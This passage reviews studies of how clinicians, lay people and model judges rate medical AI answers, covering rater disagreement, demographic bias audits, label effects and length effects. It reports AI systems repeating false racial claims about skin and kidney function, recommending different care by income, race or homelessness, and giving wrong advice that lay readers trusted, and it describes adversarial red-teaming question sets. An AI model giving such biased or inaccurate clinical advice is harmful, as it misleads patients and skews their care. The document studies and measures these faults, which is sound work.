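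The notes suggest larger differences than the flags do. Raters reported 33 safety-critical omissions, 23 of them in the three lower-scoring systems. Notes were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards, so these counts are rough. But a flag for harmful content could easily miss an answer that is dangerous because of what it omits.

### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer called the original study circular because an OpenAI model had graded answers on an OpenAI benchmark and another OpenAI model had ranked first. The team replaced the grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added the clinicians' ratings. The reviewer considered the panel only a partial fix, because the same models were still both answering questions and grading answers, and wanted the human ratings to be the main evidence. The team agreed and said so in the paper.

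The same reviewer objected that the team queried the general-purpose models through programming interfaces but the clinical products through a web browser, where hidden settings can shorten or reformat an answer. The team replied that the products offered no programming interface. It also declined a suggestion to match the answers for length or format, because clinicians see the formatting too and it affects how clear an answer is. Leaving the answers unmatched is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, but it means the scores measure presentation as well as medical knowledge, and the layouts may have given raters clues about which system they were reading.

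The other reviewer asked whether it was fair to mark down tools made for professionals on communication. The team pointed out that clinicians had written the new queries and that the communication axis measured clarity for clinicians. The team also dropped its statistical comparison of the two categories of system after the first reviewer objected that two products and three models were too few to represent them.

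Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the makers of the clinical products objected to the study after publication. UpToDate criticised it for lacking a rigorous clinical reference standard and for using a sample that others can't reproduce, since the team released only some of the queries. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the authors had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool and that it had refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, stands by the study and says the team made the required disclosures.

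### The opposite result with matched specialists

Within weeks, another blinded study reversed the ranking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty. OpenEvidence beat the same Gemini model and newer versions of GPT and Claude on all five criteria: accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Its net preference was 25 points on accuracy and 39 on source quality.

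Feng and colleagues mention that the matched specialists may have seen what the NYU study's raters missed, but their study can't test this because no unmatched physicians judged the same answers. The studies also differed in other ways. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may bring it the kind of question it answers well. All answers had identical formatting, which would have removed some of the layout problems that may have lowered OpenEvidence's clarity scores. Length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on every axis, and every system had a positive net preference on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

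OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company and agreed the plan with it. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% finished the survey. About half of those who finished already had an OpenEvidence account, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the rest. To isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers would need to have matched and unmatched physicians judge the same pairs, as the Stanford pilot did with 20 questions.

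### No clinician wrote an answer

Neither of the 2026 studies included an answer written by a clinician. The studies can help a hospital choose between AI products, but they can't show whether any product is as good or as safe as a doctor. Specialists answering the same queries might have scored lower or higher than Gemini's 3.62 out of 4.

The harm results are even harder to interpret without a clinician's answers. If six systems show no significant difference, they could all be safer than a physician or all be more dangerous. Raters object to physicians' answers too. In the Stanford pilot, five of the specialists' 20 answers failed the generalists' stricter test. A count of flagged AI answers therefore means little until the same raters have judged physicians' answers to the same questions. Feng and colleagues did not have raters score harm. In the NYU study, including one specialist's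 answer to each query would have added 300 sets of ratings to the 1,800 the team collected.

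## Comparing answers for demographic bias

Physicians in the nine-axis Med-PaLM 2 study rated 94% of answer pairs as tied on demographic bias, but their form had only a one-line question on the subject. A rater who takes bias to mean a wrong fact about some group may not flag an answer that repeats a stereotype, or one that blames patients for missing appointments at a clinic they can't reach. The question in the first Med-PaLM study was even narrower, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that it was a limited test of fairness.

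Pfohl and colleagues, whose team at Google overlapped with the Med-PaLM 2 team, wrote a more detailed rating form. They also wrote questions likely to provoke biased answers and recruited raters who work on health inequality.

### Six kinds of bias

The team drew up its list with nine US experts in fields such as law, education and health, and five physicians tried a draft on six questions. Reading Med-PaLM 2's failures led the team to add an item on biased premises. After pilot ratings, they split an item that had combined inaccuracy with leaving groups out. The final form names six kinds of bias:

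| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | An answer about joint health says young people are not at risk of joint conditions |
| Leaves out some groups' experiences | An answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth |
| Stereotypes a group | Asked about a "strong" person who chooses an unmedicated birth, the model uses a stereotyped term for people of that group |
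| Ignores causes outside people's control | An answer about cancer deaths says one group gets later diagnoses, but not that its members have less access to good care |
| Accepts a biased premise | A question describes a heart patient with a derogatory stereotype, and the answer lists risk factors without rejecting it |
| Could deprive a group of care or information | The model gives one group good information about malaria and refuses to answer another |

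Raters can check in a textbook whether young people get joint disease, but whether an answer about cancer deaths should discuss access to care is a matter of judgement, and raters with different training may reasonably disagree. In the malaria example, a rater who sees only the good answer can't know that the model refused someone else.

### The forms, questions and raters

Pfohl and colleagues used the list on three forms. On the independent form, the rater reports significant, minor or no bias and ticks the kinds that apply. On the pairwise form, the rater says which answer is more biased. As on the old form, a tie can mean that both answers are fair or that both are biased. The counterfactual form shows two questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race, with the model's answer to each. The rater says whether the ideal answers would differ, how the actual answers differ,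 and whether the two answers together show bias.

The questions form EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 items in seven sets. In the table, "red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a model fail.

| Question set | Size | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended Medical Adversarial Queries | 182 | Blunt, garbled or offensive requests, already used to test Med-PaLM 2 | How to detect breast cancer "in gay men" |
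| Equity in Health AI | 300 | Well-meant questions that touch on US health disparities | A low-income patient coughing up blood asks about lung cancer screening without insurance |
| Failure-Based Red Teaming, manual | 150 | Questions people wrote after studying Med-PaLM 2's failures | A Black patient in intensive care is short of breath, but the oxygen monitor reads 98% |
| Failure-Based Red Teaming, LLM | 3,558 (661 rated) | Med-PaLM 2's own variations on 121 questions it had answered badly | Why white people get skin cancer more often but minorities have worse outcomes |
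| Tropical and Infectious Diseases | 106 | Cases from regions where a disease is common | A patient who doesn't use mosquito nets has a fever and swollen legs |
| Counterfactual Context, manual | 123 pairs | Pairs written by people | Reducing breast cancer risk "as a White woman" or "as a Black man" |
| Counterfactual Context, LLM | 200 pairs | Pairs written by Med-PaLM 2 | The chance of a heart transplant for a Middle Eastern patient, or for a mixed-race, elderly, non-binary one |

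Swapping demographic details can easily change something medically relevant. In the transplant pair, one version adds old age, which can affect whether a patient is a candidate, so different answers would not necessarily be biased.

Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 US adults from survey panels (the "consumer" raters) gave 17,099 ratings. Five of the equity experts also had medical training. Physicians and equity experts typically spent just over a minute on each item, which is little time to spot an unstated assumption.

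### Physicians and equity experts

Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the adversarial EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of its answers to ordinary web searches. Physicians reported bias in 14.1% of the EquityMedQA answers.

The two groups' totals were similar, but their ratings differed greatly on particular sets of questions. On a mixture of 140 ordinary consumer questions and 100 of the blunt adversarial ones, equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of ratings and physicians in 7.8%. But physicians reported more bias than equity experts on the web searches and on the questions Med-PaLM 2 had written, which made up more than 40% of the adversarial questions rated. The raters' training alone does not easily explain this reversal. One equity expert rated 2,783 items and another only 39, so the habits of a few busy raters may account for some of it.

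The groups differed most clearly when they compared Med-PaLM 2 with the older Med-PaLM on ordinary questions. The table shows their choices next to those that physicians from the same pool had made using the older, one-line question.

| Raters and form | Med-PaLM 2 less biased | Med-PaLM less biased | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, one-line question | 3.6% | 1.9% | 94.5% |
| Physicians, detailed form | 2.9% | 1.1% | 96.0% |
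| Equity experts, detailed form | 19.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their procedure is generally better at detecting differences between answers, but on these questions that holds only for the equity experts. Physicians declared slightly more ties with the detailed form than with the single line, so a list of biases apparently wasn't enough to help them find more differences. With the same detailed form, equity experts found a difference about five times as often as physicians.

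The team also had both groups compare Med-PaLM 2's answers with the physician-written answers from the earlier study. Both groups favoured Med-PaLM 2 over the physicians more often than they had favoured it over Med-PaLM, and the increase was larger among equity experts. Across the comparisons, the equity experts' most common reason for favouring Med-PaLM 2 tended to be that its answers included more groups. This suggests the bias ratings partly measured length, since the physicians' answers were less than half as long as the model's, and a short answer about incontinence is more likely to cover only the most familiar kind of patient. Med-PaLM 2 had also received the instruction against bias that the original comparison had used only for adversarial questions.

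If a physician leaves men out of an answer about incontinence to save space, raters can mark the answer down on both the omission and bias axes. Equity experts may still be right that leaving groups out matters, whatever the cause.

### Consumers and the choice of counting rule

Consumer raters reported far more bias than either professional group. All three groups rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to the mixed set, with at least three consumers and normally three professionals from each group judging each answer. The results depend heavily on how many raters must object before an answer counts as biased:

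| Counting rule | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters report bias | 1.7% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Share of all ratings that report bias | 7.8% | 21.7% | 42.9% |
| At least one rater reports bias | about 21% | about 51% | not comparable |

The percentages in the last row are estimates based on the published counts and agreement figures. The row has no estimate for consumers because the number of consumers who rated each answer varied, and an answer with more raters is more likely to receive at least one objection.

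The same ratings can therefore show that physicians found bias in one answer in sixty, if a majority of raters must object, or one in five, if a single objection is enough. Neither figure is wrong, but the majority rule discards objections that only one rater was equipped to make, while the single-objection rule includes every slip and misunderstanding. The single-objection rule is more useful to a developer looking for faults, provided someone then checks the flagged answers.

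Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% among those aged 65 or over. Black participants reported it more often than white participants (59% against 37%), and the difference remained significant after the team adjusted for age and gender. Men and women did not differ significantly. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may bring a wider range of experience, but may also report bias as a precaution when they lack the expertise to judge, though the study can't separate these explanations.

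Agreement within each group was poor once chance was taken into account:

| Rating task | Raters | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (bias or none) | Physicians | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Independent (bias or none) | Equity experts | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Independent (bias or none) | Consumers | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Pairwise | Physicians | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise | Equity experts | 0.60 | 0.25 |

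The physicians' kappas are high mainly because they reported so little bias, and their pairwise alpha of 0.01 is no better than chance. The equity experts' alpha was higher, at 0.25, which suggests that other experts could also see some of the extra differences they reported. That is still low agreement, and most pairs had only one expert's rating.

### A false claim that most raters missed

Disagreement is easier to interpret when the right answer is known. Pfohl and colleagues gave both Med-PaLM models nine questions that Omiye and colleagues had written to test whether models repeat false beliefs about race. One was about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. Med-PaLM answered that skin thickness is unrelated to skin colour, but Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that both the outer layer of the skin and the layer beneath it are thicker in Black people.

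Five physicians and five equity experts rated Med-PaLM 2's answer independently, and only one in each group reported bias. Raters did no better in the pairwise comparison, although they could also see Med-PaLM's correct answer, which contradicted Med-PaLM 2's. Two of the five equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2's answer less biased, and only one chose Med-PaLM's.

Some raters may have believed the claim. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who held these beliefs also rated a Black patient's pain lower. Raters can't report an error they believe is true, so recruiting more raters won't help much if they learned the same thing.

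The kidney questions suggest the same problem. Med-PaLM 2 gave a formula that multiplies a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.21, which makes the kidneys look healthier than those of a white patient with the same blood test result. Newer, recommended formulas leave race out, but most raters reported no bias in answers that used the older formulas. The model rejected the false premises in questions about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, and the equity experts unanimously found no bias in those answers.

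Pfohl and colleagues conclude from these questions that their procedure may under-report bias, though nine questions are too few to estimate by how much. Checking answers against current guidelines would be more reliable than a vote for errors of fact like these.

### Bias that one question can't reveal

Suppose a man writes to a model, "I'm 45 and my knee has hurt for three months. Physiotherapy hasn't helped. What should I do next?" He gets advice to ask his doctor about a scan and a referral to a surgeon. A woman sends the same message and gets advice to keep exercising, take a painkiller on bad days and see her doctor if the knee is no better in six weeks.

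The model's answers to the man and the woman could each be reasonable advice, and neither mentions the patient's sex. A rater who compares the model's answer to the woman with a physician's answer to her can't know what the model told the man. If the physician recommended a scan, the rater might mark the model down for omitting it but would probably rate the two answers equal on bias. A longer form or a better-trained rater wouldn't reveal the difference, which appears only when someone changes the patient's sex and asks again.

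Pfohl and colleagues designed the counterfactual form to compare answers for demographic bias. On the pairs written by people, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and equity experts in 18.3%. When raters judged each answer alone, the share of pairs with bias reported in at least one answer was typically higher. So the form did not uncover much hidden bias in Med-PaLM 2, but the test was small. All 123 pairs came from eight templates, and the team lost 21 of the pairs to a data-processing error.

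Raters also had trouble with the form's opening question, whether the ideal answers should differ. Advice on breast cancer risk, for example, should differ between a woman and a man, and a model that gave both the same answer could fail one of them. Equity experts thought the ideal answers differed more often than physicians did. Physicians agreed only weakly with one another (alpha 0.28), and equity experts agreed no better than chance (alpha −0.07). When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias in pairs whose actual answers differed, as expected, but there was no clear pattern when they thought the ideal answers differed.

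### Swapping details across many cases

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking the model for a fixed choice, such as a level of urgency, instead of free text. Software can then count, without raters, how often the choice changes across thousands of cases.

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a language model changes the pronouns, family terms and other signs of gender in a case and leaves the rest alone, so a 66-year-old man who is short of breath after a hip replacement becomes a 66-year-old woman. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changes gender and first name together in 9,346 emergency cases, then changes each separately to see which matters. Clinicians wrote the 50 cases in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) so that the correct initial diagnosis should not depend on the patient's sex.

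*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instead starts from a case with no social background and adds a single phrase, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter. But any added phrase might change a model's answer, so comparing "insured" with "uninsured" is a stricter test than comparing "uninsured" with no phrase. A model's explanation can also be biased even when its answer doesn't change, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checks explanations for stereotypes separately from changes in answers.

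The largest of these tests found strong effects. Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds and put them to nine models. This produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account by Mount Sinai, the team's own institution. Recommendations for a case sometimes changed with the patient's background, even though the clinical details stayed the same. The models were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients.

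*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black or homeless. This extra care can do harm, because an unnecessary procedure can hurt a patient and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can distract from the real illness. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

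### Separating bias from random variation

A model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which repeating a prompt altered the chosen action in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeat pairs, depending on the model. This rate of change is the model's *noise floor*. If swapping the patient's sex changes 10% of answers and repeating the question changes 9%, the swap has had very little effect.

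Many published results don't include this check. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, swapping gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers across five commercial models. Purkayastha and colleagues found that adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to exam questions across six models. The highest of these figures is hard to explain by noise, but the lower ones are within the range that repetition alone produced in other models.

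The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose swapping the sex of 100 patients changes 12 recommendations. If six changes favour men and six favour women, the model is inconsistent but shows no sign of bias towards either sex. If 11 favour men and one favours women, a split this uneven is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006).

In their 2026 test of pain treatment, Young and Matthews gave models the same cases with patients of four races and two sexes, and compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man. They used the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, for both versions to reduce chance differences. In some runs the case stated the patient's race and sex, while in others only the name hinted at them, because a model trained to be careful about race might behave well only when someone mentions it. Each group had two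 names, so that the effect of one name wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of race.

Researchers tested four openly available models on six cases of acute pain, then 24 configurations of 17 models on those cases and 50 more written by clinicians. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger test remained significant after correction. For every comparison of estimated pain, the results ruled out a difference of one point on a ten-point scale. A few differences remained significant under a more lenient correction applied within single models, and they favoured Black patients.

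The evidence on opioids, the strongest painkillers, is weaker. In the test of four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended opioids. They cite an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. Their test could easily have missed an 11-point gap like that one, so the models might be as biased as the clinicians in that study. Young and Matthews also drafted the six acute-pain cases with an AI model, and no clinician reviewed them.

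The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. Some of this variation came from differences in software and prompt format, but a hospital that checked only for racial bias would miss it.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Omar and colleagues, who tested many more characteristics and decisions. Young and Matthews also describe a triage study that judged errors by what later happened to patients. It found harmful changes in priority when a case mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. Such social labels may affect current models more than race does. Their effects are also harder to interpret, because homelessness, unlike a patient's name, can be a legitimate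 reason to change a treatment plan.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, calls demographic bias in these models pervasive. But when Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only in the person's name, none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Whether they asked a model to rate applicants one at a time or rank them against each other affected its judgements about as much as the names did.

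A swap test compares a model with itself, so it can show that the model treats two groups differently but not whether a clinician would do better. To test that, researchers would need to give clinicians the same swapped cases. Each clinician should see only one version of a case, since anyone who saw both would notice the swap and could make the answers match.

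## What sways human and model judges

Researchers can run a swap test on judges as well as on models by keeping an answer the same and changing only its stated author, its place in the order or how much of it the judge sees at once. If the verdict changes, the medical content can't be the reason.

### Belief about the author

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, the replication of the Reddit comparison, separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its supposed author. The team took 65 of the original 195 questions and showed each of 1,454 US adults one question with one reply. Chance decided whether the reply was ChatGPT's or the physician's, and whether the team attributed it to a chatbot or a physician. Participants imagined that they had asked the question and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The averages were:

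| | Attributed to a physician | Attributed to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labeling a reply as a physician's raised its score by 0.35 points if ChatGPT wrote it and by 0.25 if a physician did. The text had about three times as much effect, since ChatGPT's replies scored roughly a point higher than the physicians' under either label. Even when the labels were correct, ChatGPT led by 0.72 points (3.30 against 2.58). Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

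The size of the label effect is less certain than it looks in the table. The team recruited 2,484 people but kept only those who passed an attention check, summarised the question correctly and could name the stated author. Of these, 978 had read a reply attributed to a physician and only 476 one attributed to a chatbot. If the groups started out equal in size, people in the chatbot groups failed the checks far more often, and those who passed may have had different attitudes to AI.

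In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran a cleaner test by giving everyone the same text. They wrote four patient questions, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers and a physician edited them. They then told participants that the author was a physician, an AI or a physician working with AI. They ran the experiment with 1,050 people of many nationalities and again with 1,230 people chosen to represent the UK population.

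Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI had been involved, and adding a physician's supervision didn't raise the ratings. The effect was small, at about 0.28 standard deviations for reliability in the first experiment. At that size, a random person who saw the physician label would rate the advice higher than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label, but they were about as likely to save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced it (18.5% of the AI group, compared with 19.3% of the physician group).

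The effect was also modest in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, which attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The stated source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it. Judging by the published test statistics, whether the advice was intuitive affected its credibility about as much as the source did.

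### Trust in inaccurate answers

People may discount an AI's advice slightly when they know its source, but this does little to protect them from bad advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. The team then chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers, and showed each lay participant ten of the 90 without naming the source.

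| Lay ratings | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers did at least as well as the doctors' in every row, though none of the differences was significant. In one exchange, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and described how to drain it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A lay reader could easily take GPT-3's answer for sensible caution.

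However, an answer could be classed as "low accuracy" if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have affected their ratings. When three of the four later rated the doctors' answers too, they scored the AI significantly lower than the doctors on accuracy, strength and completeness. Other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference on any of these measures.

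Shekar and colleagues see this as bias against AI among physicians. It may be, but the informed and blinded groups were different people, and each answer got only three ratings in each condition. The informed group had also judged the AI's answers before it saw the doctors'. A stronger test would randomly assign the same physicians to labelled and unlabelled answers.

The team also tested labels on 100 lay people. Each person read at the start of the survey that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect, except that people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had given them. With about 33 people per label, the experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Reis and colleagues found, so its mostly null results are compatible with theirs.

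### Why physicians' reactions differ

Physicians' reactions to an AI label vary more than lay people's. The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) described a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate regardless of what they believed its source was. In an earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a radiologist.

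One likely reason for the difference is that physicians can check the advice against what they know, while lay people have to rely more on its source and wording. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study that fits this explanation. Lay people's diagnostic accuracy rose by about 13% when an AI gave a correct answer with an explanation and fell by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.

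Participants in the studies also made different kinds of judgements. A patient may reasonably care whether sympathy comes from a person or a program, but a physician deciding whether to order a test has less reason to care who suggested it. All the advice in the X-ray study was correct, so its physicians had no errors to fault the AI for. Attitudes may have changed too, since the faculty study appeared after most American physicians had started using AI models.

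A study needs about 200 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. The faculty study is good evidence against a strong prejudice among such physicians, but ruling out the small effect seen in lay people would take a large study.

### Guessing who wrote an answer

These label effects can distort a blinded comparison only if raters form beliefs about who wrote each answer. Shekar and colleagues asked 98 lay people to guess. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, about what chance would give. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a rater's certainty doesn't show whether blinding has failed.

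Professionals can be much better at recognising AI answers. The Hannover raters identified nearly every chatbot answer, and the radiation oncology raters about three-quarters. Length may explain much of the difference. In Hannover the chatbot's median answer was more than twice as long as the physicians', while Shekar and colleagues' AI answers averaged 40 to 44 words and the doctors' 47. But expertise alone isn't enough, since the licensed psychologists and psychotherapists in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice either.

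The label experiments allow a rough estimate of how much bias a given guessing accuracy could cause. If raters guess correctly with probability *p*, and believing that a physician wrote an answer adds *b* points to its rating, then the bias against the chatbot is:

bias = (2*p* − 1) × *b*

The term in brackets equals Bang's blinding index when nobody answers "don't know". At 50% accuracy the bias is zero, because raters mistake the chatbot's answers for a physician's as often as they mistake the physician's for a chatbot's. In the Reddit replication, *b* is about 0.30 on the empathy scale. An index of 0.5, as in the radiation oncology study, would lower the chatbot's score by 0.15 points, and perfect recognition would lower it by 0.30, compared with a difference of about one point between the texts themselves.

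This assumes that suspecting an author has the same effect as being told, and that professionals react to labels as lay people do. If so, failed blinding would have reduced ChatGPT's lead on Reddit, so it can't explain why evaluators preferred ChatGPT. The effect also seems too weak to explain why evaluators in Hannover almost unanimously preferred physicians, unless hospital doctors penalise chatbots much more than the public does.

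Guesses about who wrote an answer are harder to interpret when researchers compare them with ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 93.55% of participants (which would fit 29 out of 31) preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This could overstate the effect of belief because, as in Hannover, the quality of the advice may have shaped the guess. Participants preferred the advice that the AI had actually written. The Reddit replication and Reis and colleagues assigned the author at random, so their much smaller effects are better estimates of how belief affects ratings.

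### Length, tone and layout

Chatbots' answers don't have to be longer than doctors' for lay people to prefer them. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in word count between the AI's and the doctors' answers, yet participants preferred the high-accuracy AI answers. That comparison favoured the AI, because the team had selected those answers for accuracy but had not screened the doctors'. A fairer estimate combines the results for high- and low-accuracy AI answers in the proportions that physicians found among all 150 answers (56% high and 44% low). By that estimate, lay people would judge about 91% of GPT-3's answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors'.

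Clearer writing may account for some of this. Participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors', although a standard readability formula showed no significant difference. The doctors had posted quickly, and their answers include clipped sentences and misspellings such as "circulaiton". Lay readers may infer from the careless typing that the medical advice is careless too.

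Tone matters too. For the Reddit replication, eleven students who didn't know AI was involved coded both sets of replies for 13 features. The largest difference was that the physicians' replies seemed more rushed. ChatGPT's showed more personal attention, used more collaborative language, encouraged follow-up more often and had a clearer structure. The physicians were more directive, and both used similar amounts of jargon. Groups of these features explained 62% of the variation in how empathetic people found the physicians' replies, compared with 22% for ChatGPT's. The figure may be lower for ChatGPT because its style is too uniform for these features to separate its better replies from its worse ones.

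Professional raters can find a reply more empathetic without finding it more helpful. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which lay people rated ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep as more helpful and more empathetic than specialists' answers. Professionals also rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic, but they found the specialists' answers more helpful.

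In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the influence of length and style by changing the rating task. They took 100 patient questions from the health app K Health, each with an answer by physicians, and added answers by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three rating each answer. They judged some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, with the rest of the answer visible, then swapped tasks. In the sentence task, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

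| | Physicians | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 106 | 124 | 170 |
| Correctness, whole answer | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Correctness, by sentence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Relevance, whole answer | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Relevance, by sentence | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Communicates risks, whole answer | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Communicates risks, by sentence | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

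Raters scored the physicians' answers lowest on correctness when judging whole answers, but level with GPT-4's when judging single sentences. Bologna and colleagues hypothesize that raters mistake length and polish for correctness, and that judging one sentence at a time prevents this. However, their figures don't fit a simple effect of length. GPT-4's answers were only 17% longer than the physicians' but scored much higher when judged whole, while Llama's were 60% longer and scored no higher than GPT-4's. Style or completeness may matter more than length.

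Rating answers sentence by sentence also hides a weakness of short answers. In the ibuprofen example, a rater who judged only Answer A's sentence on iron tablets and liquorice would find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from a warning that Answer A omits. Bologna and colleagues asked about risks separately, so an answer with little detail shouldn't have lost marks for correctness, but physicians rating a whole answer may not separate correctness from risk.

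Whether judges should rate whole answers or individual sentences depends on the quality being rated. Rating sentences raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 on Randolph's kappa, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. Judges had trouble agreeing in both tasks on whether an answer communicated risks. Kappa was 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the team combined the ratings. These values are poor for a lenient measure, and failing to mention risks is the kind of omission that matters most for safety. The full sentence task took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for the whole-answer task, though judging three sentences gave similar ratings to judging six.

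None of these experiments changed an answer's length while keeping its medical content the same. The closest evidence is from Ben Shitrit and colleagues, who compared answers of similar length, layout and style and found no significant overall difference between human and AI answers. To test the effect of length alone, researchers could add true but unnecessary sentences to half of the physicians' answers and see whether raters judge the longer answers more correct.

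### How closely model judges match physicians

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a *model judge*, a language model that rates answers in place of a person. Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions as their physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another, and sometimes better, but it agreed with them less on risks. Asking it to judge single sentences didn't consistently help.

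The high Randolph's kappa for correctness is limited evidence that the model can judge answers, because the physicians accepted nearly all of them. A model that marked every answer correct without reading it would also get a high kappa. A useful test would check whether the model finds the few answers that physicians reject. Agreement also varies by subject. Bologna and colleagues cite one study in which experts and a GPT model agreed on correctness 75% of the time, and another in which agreement was much lower in dietetics and mental health.

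Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, tested model judges on pairwise comparisons and released doctors' verdicts. They used questions that people had typed into a medical chatbot and compared four pairs of language models, on 100 questions per pair. Two doctors judged each pair of answers on correctness, helpfulness, harmfulness, reasoning, efficiency and bias. The doctors could choose either answer or call the two equally good or equally bad.

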